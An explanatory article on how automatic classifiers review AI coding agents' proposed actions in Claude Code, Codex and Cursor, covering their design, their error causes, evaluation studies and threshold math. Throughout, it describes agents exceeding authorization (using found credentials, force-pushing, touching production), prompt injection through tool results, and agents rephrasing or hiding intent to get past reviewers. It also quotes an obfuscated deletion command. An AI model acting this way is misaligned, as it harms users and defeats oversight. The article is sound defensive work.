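# Tuning, testing and learning to trust automatic risk classifiers for AI agent actions

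## What does an automatic risk classifier for agent actions do?

An automatic risk classifier for agent actions is a program that decides whether an AI agent may take a step it has proposed. The agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a file editor or a web browser. An action is one proposed step that can change something, such as a command, a file edit, a message to a server or a code change submitted for merging. The classifier is usually a second language model with a written policy. It reads the proposed action and some of the surrounding conversation, then allows the action, blocks it or passes it to a person.

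Three widely used coding agents gained such classifiers within about ten weeks in 2026. Anthropic launched auto mode for its agent Claude Code on 24 March (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). OpenAI added Auto-review to its agent Codex in April, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, released a feature also called Auto-review on 29 May.

### The choice before 2026

Until then, a developer using a coding agent mostly chose between approving each command or file change and letting the agent run without stopping. Anthropic's flag for turning the checks off is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and the Codex equivalent is Full Access mode.

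Neither setting suits long tasks. People who must approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless, stop reading what they approve, a problem usually called approval fatigue. Users accept 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Some people also exempt certain commands from approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with the word "python". That exempts almost anything, since a Python program can do whatever the user's account can do. Others switch the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions still started with the checks off in June 2026, about three months after auto mode came out, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

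A third option was the sandbox, an enforced boundary that keeps an agent from reaching other files, machines or networks. A sandbox needs no judgment about individual commands, but somebody has to configure it for each new capability, and much ordinary work, such as fetching a package or pushing code to a server, has to cross the boundary. It also does not assess what an action means. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, a preprint that proposes a rival checking tool, gives the example of an agent that sends out a customer database over a connection the sandbox permits. Fixed rules match only the text of a command, so a rule against `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything on a disk, does not match `r=rm; $r -rf /`, which has the same effect.

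So there was a gap for something that reads an action in context. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might propose a harmful one:

- The agent is overeager. It understands the goal but goes past what the user authorized, e.g. by using a credential it happened to find.
- It makes an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy.
- It has read a prompt injection: text planted in a web page, file or tool output to make the agent follow someone else's instructions.
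- The model is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently observe in practice.

Anthropic tuned its classifier to the first two because its incident log contains examples of both. In one incident, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. In another, an agent tried to restructure a production database.

### Two ways to be wrong

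For the purpose of counting errors, a harmful action is one that the classifier should stop because it does damage or goes beyond what the user authorized. Whether an action is harmful therefore depends on what the user said as well as on the command. Deleting a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) is harmless if the user named that branch, but harmful if the agent guessed which one to delete. Each verdict falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the action was harmful and whether the classifier stopped it.

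| | Classifier lets the action run | Classifier stops the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless action** | Correct | False block (false positive) |
| **Harmful action** | Miss (false negative) | Correct |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the classifier stops. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through, and recall is one minus the miss rate.

In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 990 harmless and 10 harmful, and the classifier stops 20 of the harmless ones and 8 of the harmful ones. Its false-positive rate is 20/990, about 2%. Its miss rate is 2/10, or 20%, and its recall is 80%. The false-positive rate and the miss rate have different denominators, so neither can be calculated from the other, or from the total of 28 stopped actions. A low false-positive rate is also easy to get by itself, because a classifier that approves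 everything has a false-positive rate of zero.

### The path of one command

Suppose a user types "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server and proposes a command to delete the ones whose names match a pattern. Anthropic adapted this case from its incident log as an example of what auto mode should block.

The command is first checked against fixed rules, which involve no model. A deny rule stops it and an allow rule lets it run. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives some of the company's own allow rules, such as those for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change, and `kubectl get`, which lists what is running on a cluster. Both commands only read information. In Claude Code, switching to auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one covering the whole shell, because the most dangerous commands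 would otherwise never reach the classifier. Suppose no rule covers deleting branches.

The next step exempts classes of action that somebody has judged safe. In Codex and Cursor, a command that can run inside the sandbox does so without review. Claude Code instead exempts certain kinds of action, including reading files and most edits inside the project folder, because version control lets the user see and undo those edits. The branch deletion has to contact a server, and the default Codex sandbox has no network access, so in Codex the command moves on to the classifier. Cursor's default sandbox allows connections to a list of common developer hosts, including github.com, so there the deletion may run without review.

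The classifier now compares the command with the request. It blocks the command because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to reverse, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its command, and can try a narrower command or ask the user which branches to delete.

Most actions never reach the automatic reviewer. In a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 ran in the sandbox without review. The other 720 were requests to leave the sandbox, each of which would have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

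So the classifier judged about 7% of the actions and stopped about 1% of those. OpenAI labels the snapshot illustrative and warns that the ratios depend on the use case, the environment and the sandbox settings. The snapshot also doesn't include how many of the 713 approvals were misses or how many of the 7 denials were false blocks. The sandbox was the only check on the other 9,280 actions before they ran, so a badly drawn sandbox boundary would allow harm that no improvement to the classifier could prevent.

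### Why a second model does the judging

Trębacz and colleagues argue for using a separate model to review the agent's actions, rather than relying on training or instructing the agent to be careful. Developers optimize the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. A separate reviewer has a narrower job, and its policy is easier to evaluate and improve on its own. However, when both models come from the same company, they probably share many blind spots.

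Some experimental support for this predates the products. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) built three tests from the same 328 risky situations, using another language model to simulate the tools. The knowledge test described a situation and an action in general terms and asked the model whether the action was risky. The identification test showed the model the full record of an agent's steps and asked the same question. In the execution test, the model was the agent. It received the record up to just before the risky step and had to continue.

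All nine models scored above 98% on knowledge, between 60% and 88% on identification, and between 5% and 26% on execution. GPT-4o, for instance, recognized 81% of the risky records but acted safely in only 9% of the same situations. The gap between recognizing a risk and avoiding it did not shrink in more capable models, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, had it too.

Tang and colleagues then added a verifier, a separate call to the same model that criticized each proposed action before it ran. An extra step helped the verifier by restating the situation in general terms. Across the eight models in this part of the study, safe execution rose by an average of 55 percentage points, to between 45% and 80%. The gain came from asking each model to judge an action instead of producing one, not from any added knowledge.

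These numbers need some discounting, though. Written safety instructions to the agent, with no verifier, accounted for about 31 of those 55 points. All 328 situations were risky, so a model that answered "yes, risky" to everything would have passed the first two tests, and the near-perfect knowledge scores don't show how often a model would wrongly block safe actions. The situations also came only from runs in which an agent did something risky, which pushes the execution scores down. A language model did the grading, only the top safety score counted as a pass, and the tested models date from 2023 to early 2025. The finding that judging risk is easier than abstaining from it seems solid enough, but the size of the gap in current agents is unknown.

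### Three designs

The three products differ in what they give the separate judge to read. The table draws on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, and Cursor's *Run Modes* and *Auto-review Run Mode* announcement.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actions it judges** | Whatever the rules and exemptions leave over: mainly shell commands and network operations | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary | Shell commands, web fetches and calls to connected tools that are not on the allowlist and do not run in the sandbox |
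| **What it receives** | User messages, tool calls other than read-only lookups, the user's CLAUDE.md instruction file | User messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and outputs, the request itself | The call, the user's current request, the user's custom instructions, any project file it opens |
| **Outside its view or remit** | The agent's prose, tool results | The agent's hidden reasoning, routine actions inside the sandbox | Commands that run in the sandbox |
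| **Model** | Claude Sonnet 5 by default | GPT-5.4 Thinking at low reasoning effort (April 2026) | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, with Claude Haiku as fallback |

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier with two stages. The first outputs a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reads the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the second, which takes more compute, rarely runs. The second stage removes most of the false blocks but also releases a few harmful actions that the first had caught. Qwen Code, another coding agent, has a similar arrangement, according to its documentation page *Auto Mode*.

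More unusually, Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose and tool results from the classifier. The agent's prose could include a persuasive rationalization ("the user implicitly approved this earlier") that leads the classifier to a bad verdict, and tool results can contain prompt injections. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs tool results. For example, if a planted file makes the agent send its passwords to an outside address, that action is unauthorized whatever prompted it. A separate probe scans tool results on their way to the agent and attaches a warning to anything suspicious.

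In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on a set of 52 real overeager actions when it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results. It missed the fewest when it was given only tool calls, without the user's messages, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Because the set was so small, the ranking of these variants is suggestive at best.

When tool results are hidden and the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123", a name the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. The current rules include a workaround for a related case, in which an agent proposes to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable and the value came only from earlier command output. The classifier blocks the deletion until the agent writes out the literal path or the user names it. Anthropic has also restored some of the missing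 facts through trusted channels. For example, Claude Code itself now runs `git status` before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and passes the result to the classifier.

Because its decisions depend heavily on what the user said, the classifier has to interpret authorization narrowly. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction. If the user says "don't push", the classifier treats pushing as blocked for the rest of the session, unless the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message. When one agent delegates work to another, its instruction looks like a user's message to the second agent, so everything in it appears authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews the whole history of actions when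 the results come back.

Codex's auto-review keeps the main agent's sandbox limits on files and network access the same and changes only who decides when the agent asks to exceed them. OpenAI calls this a reviewer swap rather than a grant of permission. The reviewer is itself a Codex agent and can run read-only checks to gather missing context, though it rarely does.

The reviewer receives more than Anthropic's classifier does, including tool outputs and the agent's visible updates. That should help with provenance, since this material often shows where "job abc123" came from. But an instruction planted in a tool output, which Anthropic's classifier would not receive, could in principle reach the reviewer as well as the agent. Trębacz and colleagues justify having a separate reviewer but not giving it this extra material. They report that human and automated attackers working for OpenAI found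 cases in which they could mislead the reviewer into approving commands, but they don't specify whether the attacks came through tool outputs. They also note that a model that strategically hid its intent could write a request that looks benign, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where actions don't go to the reviewer.

Cursor designed its classifier to limit delay, because it runs before the tool call and the agent has to wait for it. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe choosing a small model and running it over the connection the agent already has open, since a separate service would have added a round trip to every review. Contrary to their expectations, the models that reason least weren't always the fastest, because a model that struggled with the policy could take more time and use more tokens to reach a worse answer.

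Cursor's classifier can read, list and search files in the project before it decides, because a command like `python script.py` is safe or unsafe depending on what is in the script. Anthropic's classifier can see what is in a script if the agent wrote it during the session, because the tool call that wrote it is in the transcript. Anthropic describes no comparable way to check a script that was there beforehand. However, a classifier that opens files also reads whatever an attacker has put in them, and Gomes and McPeak do not discuss that risk. Cursor has not published a complete list of what its classifier receives, so a full comparison with the other two isn't possible.

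All three companies tell users not to treat the classifier as a guarantee. An earlier edition of Cursor's *Run Modes* had the heading "Auto-review is not a security boundary".

### After a block

An ordinary permission prompt halts the work until someone answers. All three products instead return the refusal to the agent and let it continue, which makes false blocks much less disruptive. Anthropic believes that a false block usually leads to one retry, whereas ending the session at every block would make long tasks unworkable even at a very low false-positive rate.

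However, an agent can use its next attempt to get around the block. Codex therefore returns the reviewer's reasons and tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, but to find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask. Claude Code at first did something similar, but in current versions the agent in most sessions receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" and has to infer what was wrong. In Cursor the agent gets an explanation, and if it still proposes the action, the user sees an approval prompt.

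Claude Code and Codex also limit how often the classifier can block an agent before they step in. Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user after 3 consecutive blocks or 20 in total in a session. An allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the total, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after 3 consecutive denials, or after 10 within the last 50 reviews. Without a cap, an agent that kept rephrasing a harmful action would probably get it past any imperfect classifier eventually.

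During an unattended run, there is nobody to ask when the agent hits the limit. In March 2026, Claude Code ended the run at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action still does not run, but the agent keeps working, so the limits no longer stop a series of attempts in unattended runs.

Users can overrule the classifier, within limits. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of the exact action that the reviewer denied. The reviewer then checks the retry with the user's approval added to its input, and can still deny it. In Claude Code, a user can retry a blocked action with manual approval. Anthropic has since added a category of "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets to outside parties. The classifier should never approve these, so a user who still wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

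### Whole code changes

A classifier can also judge a pull request, which is a set of edits that a developer or an agent submits for merging into a shared code base. Traditionally, another person reads the edits before they are merged. In systems at Meta and Vercel, a classifier instead estimates the risk of the change, and that estimate determines whether a person must review it. A false block here sends a harmless change to a human reviewer, and a miss merges a harmful one that no person has read. The classifier has more to read than when it judges a single action, but it usually has more time, and a bad merge can often be undone, unlike the deletion of a database. Automatic code review does not always determine whether a person must look at the change. In an account of a code reviewer that it trained for Codex, OpenAI reports that every pull request inside the company gets an automatic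 review. That review is a second opinion, and it would be a risk classifier in the sense used here only if a favourable verdict meant that no person had to look.

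## Why does a new classifier misjudge actions?

Most of a new classifier's errors have one of six causes. The classifier may misread what the user authorized, lack a fact about the action, or lack information about the company's systems. Its written policy may be vague, its developers may have trained it on a different kind of input, or they may have had too few real harmful actions to tune it on. Some causes mainly produce false blocks, some mainly produce missed harmful actions, and the remedies differ.

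### Misread authorization

Auto mode's classifier missed about nine (17%) of the 52 real overeager actions in Anthropic's test set. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent, even though it did not cover the action.

For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (the pull request), and the agent proposes a force-push. An ordinary push adds new commits (saved sets of edits) to the branch on the server. A force-push replaces the server's version of the branch with the agent's version, and any commits missing from the agent's copy disappear from the branch. An agent might reasonably combine ten untidy commits into one, find that the server rejects an ordinary push because the two histories no longer match, and add `--force`.

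The classifier's instructions have it check the block rules, then the exceptions, then the user's intent. Force-pushing over history matches a block rule, so the verdict depends on whether the user asked for it. The user asked for a tidy pull request, which a force-push can produce, but the request doesn't mention overwriting anything on the server, and someone who only wanted leftover debugging lines removed would not expect it. Anthropic's configuration guide for auto mode requires a message that directly and specifically describes the action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, but "clean up the repo" does not. The launch version of the policy already contained much the same principle, but the classifier misapplied it. It made a similar mistake when it treated a user's earlier approval of one comparable action as standing permission.

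The classifier's quick first stage missed only 6.6% of the same actions, so its second, reasoning stage cleared more than half of those that the full classifier missed. That fits Anthropic's explanation, since a model with room to reason can also find a justification for an action, although Anthropic does not make this connection. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The full classifier missed only about nine actions, though, so "most" could mean five or six.

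Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested whether a model follows authorization, separately from whether it recognizes a dangerous operation. They wrote 50 scenarios with AI assistance. Each scenario places one operation, with exactly the same arguments, in four contexts that differ only in the evidence about permission. Two contexts permit the operation and two forbid it, so a model that always approves or always blocks gets exactly half of them right. In one context, for example, a $75 refund is permitted because an active delegation covers refunds up to $100. A refund like that becomes forbidden once somebody revokes the delegation.

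Three annotators with security experience labelled the 200 contexts independently. They agreed on 186 and settled the rest by discussion. Ten scenarios were used to check that the software worked, and the other 40 made up the test, with 80 lawful and 80 forbidden cases. The third column below includes lawful actions that were stopped only because the model returned no usable verdict.

| Configuration | Forbidden actions allowed (of 80) | Lawful actions blocked (of 80) | No usable verdict (of 160) |
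|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without reasoning | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| NeMo Guardrails self-check | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 34 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 4 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 0 | 0 |

Two configurations made no errors, so some current models can follow authorization when the evidence is complete and explicit. The three in the middle of the table erred in both directions. The configurations differ in prompts and output limits (PolicyGuard could write only four tokens), so the table isn't a ranking of the underlying models.

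A second, harder set contains 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control systems, whose software computes the right answers. Qwen3.5-27B was correct on 99.1% of them. Safeguard, which made no errors on the first set, denied 174 of the 767 permitted requests, and Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 forbidden ones. Safeguard denied an employee's request to view an expense she had submitted because it failed to apply the rules that submitters can edit an expense and editors can view it. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved only one request, which let a user view a whole folder because he owned one document inside it.

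Few cases in either set resemble "clean up the PR". Each case supplies a policy and a record of who granted what, and the model has to apply the policy to the record. In a coding session, the only sign of permission is often a casual remark, and a perfect score on explicit grants is weak evidence that a model will interpret such remarks correctly. Jing and colleagues also didn't test the classifiers in Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, and only 24 of the 160 cases concern software operations.

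Some guardrails judge whether an action is authorized by estimating how much outside text, such as a web page, influenced it. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) found that when the outside text conflicted with the user's request, these guardrails could flag or block an action that the user still authorized. Raising the threshold until no harmless case was flagged left 75% of unauthorized actions undetected with a scorer based on a Llama model and 62.5% with one based on a Gemma model.

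### Missing facts

Sometimes a classifier misjudges a command only because it doesn't know what the command does. The command `make clean && make` normally deletes old build files and compiles a program again, but each project has its own file, the Makefile, that defines what "clean" deletes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one project's Makefile deletes a folder of build output and another's deletes the source code and the repository's history. A classifier that reads only the command can't tell the two apart, so it will tend to either allow both and miss the harmful one, or block both and falsely block the harmless one.

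Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks around this problem. In each, the user asks the agent to run a tool, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a safe version with the same files, request and command, but with harmless code inside the tool.

The study's own approver, a language model, first judged these commands from the conversation alone. It blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. Claude Code's auto mode blocked only 3.9% of the twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when nothing checked the agent. The study ran auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier model, so these figures don't describe the product as Anthropic ships it. Making either system stricter or more lenient would mostly have reduced one kind of error by increasing the other.

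The approver did much better with information about each command's effects. The study's system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated container with no network access. It records which files changed, which connections the command attempted and which credentials it read, and gives the approver a short summary. If the approver blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. With this information the approver blocked 1.0% of the safe twins, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

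When the same model predicted an action's effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the twins, apparently because a prediction left some uncertainty. This matters for Cursor's classifier, which can open a script before it decides. Reading the script may not be enough to judge the action when that script calls another, or when the tool is a compiled program rather than readable code.

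Caper's developers got these results on a benchmark they built so that the harm would not be visible in the command. They ran each task once, and no attacker tried to fool the system, e.g. with a tool that behaves well until it is outside the container. The main comparison is still convincing, because the twins differ only in the information the classifier lacks.

The classifier can also lack facts about the repository. `git reset --hard` is harmless in a clean folder but may destroy a day's work in one with uncommitted edits, which is why Claude Code checks `git status`.

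The risk of pushing code to a server depends on who can read the repository there. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier treats a repository as private unless its host and name indicate otherwise or something in the conversation shows that it is public. The classifier receives a user's message saying that the repository is public, but not a tool result in which the agent finds this out. If a public repository is wrongly treated as private, the classifier is likely to allow a push that makes confidential code public. Anthropic has since added a check of whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted.

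### Unfamiliar surroundings

A classifier also needs information about which systems belong to the user's company. By default, auto mode treats only the working folder and the servers already linked to the current repository as trusted. Everything else counts as external, and sending data there looks like a leak. A newly deployed classifier may therefore block a push to another of the company's repositories or a write to the team's cloud storage. These false blocks recur every time the agent needs the same destination.

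The remedy is to describe the company's code hosts, storage, internal domains and services in a setting called `autoMode.environment`. The entries are ordinary prose, and Anthropic advises writing them as if describing the infrastructure to a new engineer. It suggests starting with the company's code-hosting organization and main internal services, which clears up the most common false blocks, then adding domains and storage, and filling in the rest as further blocks come up. Claude Code can also draft the list from the project's files and the hosts in recent commands, and it offers to do so if the list is still empty after the classifier has blocked several actions.

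The same setting describes what needs extra protection. Until someone names the company's production systems, the classifier relies on a broad guess, such as treating any machine with "prod" in its name as sensitive. It could then treat a disposable test machine as sensitive because its name contains "prod", or miss a production database whose name doesn't.

Careless configuration can replace false blocks with misses, where the classifier allows actions it should block. The classifier stops treating anything on the trusted list as external, so an overly broad entry leaves a route to outside systems open. Each rule list has a marker, `$defaults`, that keeps the built-in rules in force. If a team writes its own list of blocked actions and omits the marker, it discards the built-in rules in that list, including those against force-pushes and production deployments. The classifier ignores any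 `autoMode` settings stored inside the project folder, because otherwise a downloaded project written by somebody else could supply its own permissions.

### A vague policy

Language models usually choose each word at random from a weighted set of candidates, so the same input can produce different verdicts. If the policy clearly settles a case, one verdict gets most of the weight and the result rarely changes. But suppose a policy forbids "disruptive changes to shared resources" and an agent proposes to restart a test server that two teams use. The wording leaves unclear whether a restart is disruptive and whether a test server is a shared resource, so the model may allow the restart in one run and block it in the next. The result is an occasional false block or miss, depending on which verdict is right.

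While building Cursor's classifier, Gomes and McPeak looked for actions that it judged inconsistently. When it allowed the same action six times and blocked it four times, the policy or the prompt was usually underspecified, and they tightened the wording.

Besides wording, the model and the difficulty of the case may also cause misjudgments. Jing and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B three times on the same 160 cases with the same written policies, asking for a verdict without reasoning. It allowed 3, 0 and 14 of the forbidden actions, and blocked 23, 39 and 9 of the lawful ones. Under the same conditions, the larger Qwen3.5-27B allowed between 0 and 2 forbidden actions and blocked 6 or 7 lawful ones. Since the policies were identical, the extra instability came from the smaller model. Some cases are hard for people too. The three human annotators shared a written guideline but still disagreed on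 14 of the 200 contexts.

The software may also block an action because it can't read the classifier's response. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to return its decision together with the policy requirements and supporting evidence in a set format, its output was unreadable in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, and each failure stopped the action. The model let through at most two forbidden actions per run, so its protection would have looked excellent to anyone who counted only stopped actions. Forcing the output into a fixed schema made every verdict readable, and the model then completed 68 or 69 of the 80 lawful actions instead of 10 to 13. Claude Code also denies an action when the classifier's response is unreadable, but it leaves those denials out of its list of recent denials, and according to the configuration guide, users should treat them separately.

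### Training on another kind of input

Some classifiers are small models that developers train on labelled examples, without a written policy. They can score very well on text that resembles those examples and badly on anything else.

One example comes from *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), which describes a security design for agents. Its open-source implementation passes each proposed action through several checks. One check is a small detector trained on about 16,000 labelled samples of prompt-injection text, which was 98.8% accurate on samples held back from the same dataset. Another is a general language model that receives only the action's type and contents, without the conversation or a description of the task.

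Fokou sent 50 legitimate actions through these checks, including file edits, emails, requests to approved addresses and everyday commands such as `npm install`. In the strictest setting, the system blocked 18 of them. The detector caused 14 of these blocks by classifying file writes, deletions, emails and web requests as injections with a confidence of 1.00. Real attacks can't score higher than that, so changing the threshold would not have fixed these errors. Fokou attributes them to a mismatch between injection text and the contents of agent actions. The language model caused the other 4 blocks, on commands it couldn't classify without information about the task, and Fokou warns that these might not recur in another run.

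In the default setting, the detector skips seven types of action, including file writes and emails, and the language model judges them instead. In this test, that removed the false blocks, and all 50 legitimate actions went through. The system missed only 3 of 280 simulated attacks, while the strictest setting had stopped all 280. But Fokou chose which types to skip because the detector misfired on them, and added rules after early tests exposed gaps, so the default result probably overstates how well the system works. Fifty actions are also too few to show that false blocks are rare in ordinary use.

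*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), an independent study with similar findings, tested fifteen injection detectors on the results that tools return to agents. These detectors do a job like that of Claude Code's scanning probe, not its action classifier. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, but 30.1% and 66.9% of harmless tool results in two agent benchmarks. Another, PIGuard, gave its highest injection score to a message that read "Password updated."

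The mismatch also causes missed attacks. With its threshold set for 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in the BIPIA benchmark but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, one of the two agent benchmarks. Its developers had trained it on more than a thousand complete BIPIA inputs. They had also trained it on 53 of the 62 attack instructions from another collection, but as short prompts. When Liu placed the instructions from that collection inside tool results, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the ones it had trained on and 55.8% of the others, so training on an attack's wording did not help when the surrounding format was new. The best detector on both agent benchmarks had been trained on agent-style inputs and raised almost no false alarms, although Liu could examine the training data of only two detectors.

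A related mismatch explains the last row of the authorization table. Qwen3Guard was trained to recognize unsafe content, and a refund request contains none, no matter who makes it. A larger version of the same model blocked nothing in Wu and colleagues' tests with hidden effects.

### Few real harmful examples

Developers tune a classifier by studying its mistakes, and at the start they have far more harmless actions to study than harmful ones. For its launch tests, Anthropic had 10,000 real actions for measuring false blocks and 52 for measuring misses. The second set was small because each example required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice and label it. OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions would yield only 7 known harmful examples even if every denial were correct.

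This imbalance mainly causes the classifier to miss harmful actions. A false block that affects one harmless action in a hundred will show up about a hundred times in a sample of 10,000, so the developers can see the pattern and correct it. But a type that makes up one in a hundred harmful actions will probably not appear among 52 examples. The examples also leave out harmful actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. A classifier may overlook the same ones.

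Developers usually make up for a shortage of real examples by inventing some. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases to test safety because traffic inside OpenAI contains too few dangerous situations, and Gomes and McPeak generated cases in which an agent reads secrets, changes production data or follows untrusted instructions. Invented cases fill known gaps but help less with harms that the developers haven't thought of, and the danger may be more obvious in a generated case than in a real session.

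### Errors that more context can fix

Unfamiliar surroundings are the easiest cause to remove, because somebody in the company already knows which servers the company owns and only has to write them down. Missing facts take more engineering, because someone has to build a trusted channel for each fact that keeps planted instructions out. Rewriting can improve vague policies, and a detector with the wrong training can be retrained, replaced or bypassed. These fixes are ordinary maintenance, and most of the errors they remove are false blocks.

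Misread consent is a different problem, because the classifier already has the user's words. On the harder set in Jing and colleagues' study, requiring Safeguard as well as Qwen3.5-27B to approve each request removed the one wrong approval but rejected 171 more lawful requests. Using a stronger model looks more promising. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's tests more powerful models were better at detecting risk and at working out what the user intended, though they give no figures for the comparison.

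Context and judgment also depend on each other. Wu and colleagues repeated their experiment with a weaker model as the approver. Once it received the observed effects of each command, it blocked 4.9% of the safe twins instead of 53.9%. But the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, a difference of about eight tasks, which could be chance. The weaker model still approved many of the commands despite receiving evidence of damage.

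## Where should the line between low and high risk be set?

Even with every relevant fact, a classifier often can't determine with certainty whether an action is harmful, so somebody has to set a threshold, the level of estimated risk at which an action is stopped. Where to set it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so a team can't work it out from the classifier's accuracy alone.

### The cost rule

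Let p be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, C_block the cost of a false block and C_miss the cost of a miss. Blocking is a mistake only if the action is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block. Allowing is a mistake only if the action is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

and solving for p gives the threshold:

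p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

Suppose a false block wastes 1 minute and a miss takes 1,000 minutes, or about two working days, to repair. The threshold for blocking is then a 1/1,001 probability of harm, just under 0.1%, so the classifier should block even an action that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Blocking 1,000 such actions would waste 998 minutes, while allowing them would let through two harmful ones, which would take 2,000 minutes to repair.

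The time lost to a false block depends mostly on what happens next, so a classifier can be much stricter if the agent recovers quickly. Trębacz and colleagues report that inside OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable way to continue after more than half of its denials. Suppose half of all false blocks waste one minute, and the other half hold up the task for 30 minutes until the user returns. The average loss is 15.5 minutes, and the threshold is about 1.5%. If the agent always recovered within a minute, the threshold would fall to 0.1%. If every false block ended an overnight run and wasted eight hours, it would rise to 32%.

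The rule changes slightly when the classifier passes an action to a person instead of blocking it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the threshold for this case in *Act or Escalate?*. The person spends the same time whether or not the action was harmful, so the threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. With costs of 1 and 1,000, the two rules give almost the same threshold, but with costs of 1 and 2, the threshold is 50% for review and 33% for blocking. The derivation also assumes that the person's answer is correct, which is optimistic if the reviewer has approval fatigue.

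### When a score is a probability

The cost rule works only if p is a real probability. A classifier is calibrated, in the narrow sense, if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about one in ten of the actions it scores at 10% are harmful. A reliability table checks this by grouping labelled actions by score. The example below uses invented data for 10,000 actions.

| Average score in the group | Actions | Harmful actions implied by the scores | Harmful actions found | Observed rate |
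|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 0.9 | 18 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 16 | 2% |
| 50% | 150 | 75 | 45 | 30% |
| 99% | 50 | 49.5 | 35 | 70% |

This classifier ranks the groups correctly but is overconfident at both ends. A threshold of 0.1% lets the whole first group run, although the real rate of harm there is twice the threshold.

Such a table is usually summarised by the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between score and observed rate, weighted by the number of actions in each group. Here it is 0.7 percentage points, which looks excellent but hides the problem. The standard calculation makes this worse by using wide groups. *ProbGuard* (2026), which estimates the risk of a model's answer while the model is still writing it, uses ten groups of equal width, so the lowest covers every score from 0 to 10%, including those near a threshold of 0.1%. Checking the scores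 near that threshold takes thousands of labelled actions.

Three standard corrections convert raw scores into better probabilities:

- Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, a slope and a shift, to labelled cases.
- Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each score, log(p / (1 − p)), by one fitted number. A number above 1 pulls overconfident scores towards 50%.
- Isotonic regression fits a staircase of any shape that never goes down. It is the most flexible of the three and needs the most data.

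These corrections keep the actions in the same order, though isotonic regression can give neighbouring scores the same value. If a classifier scores a harmless action as riskier than a harmful one, no correction will separate the two properly.

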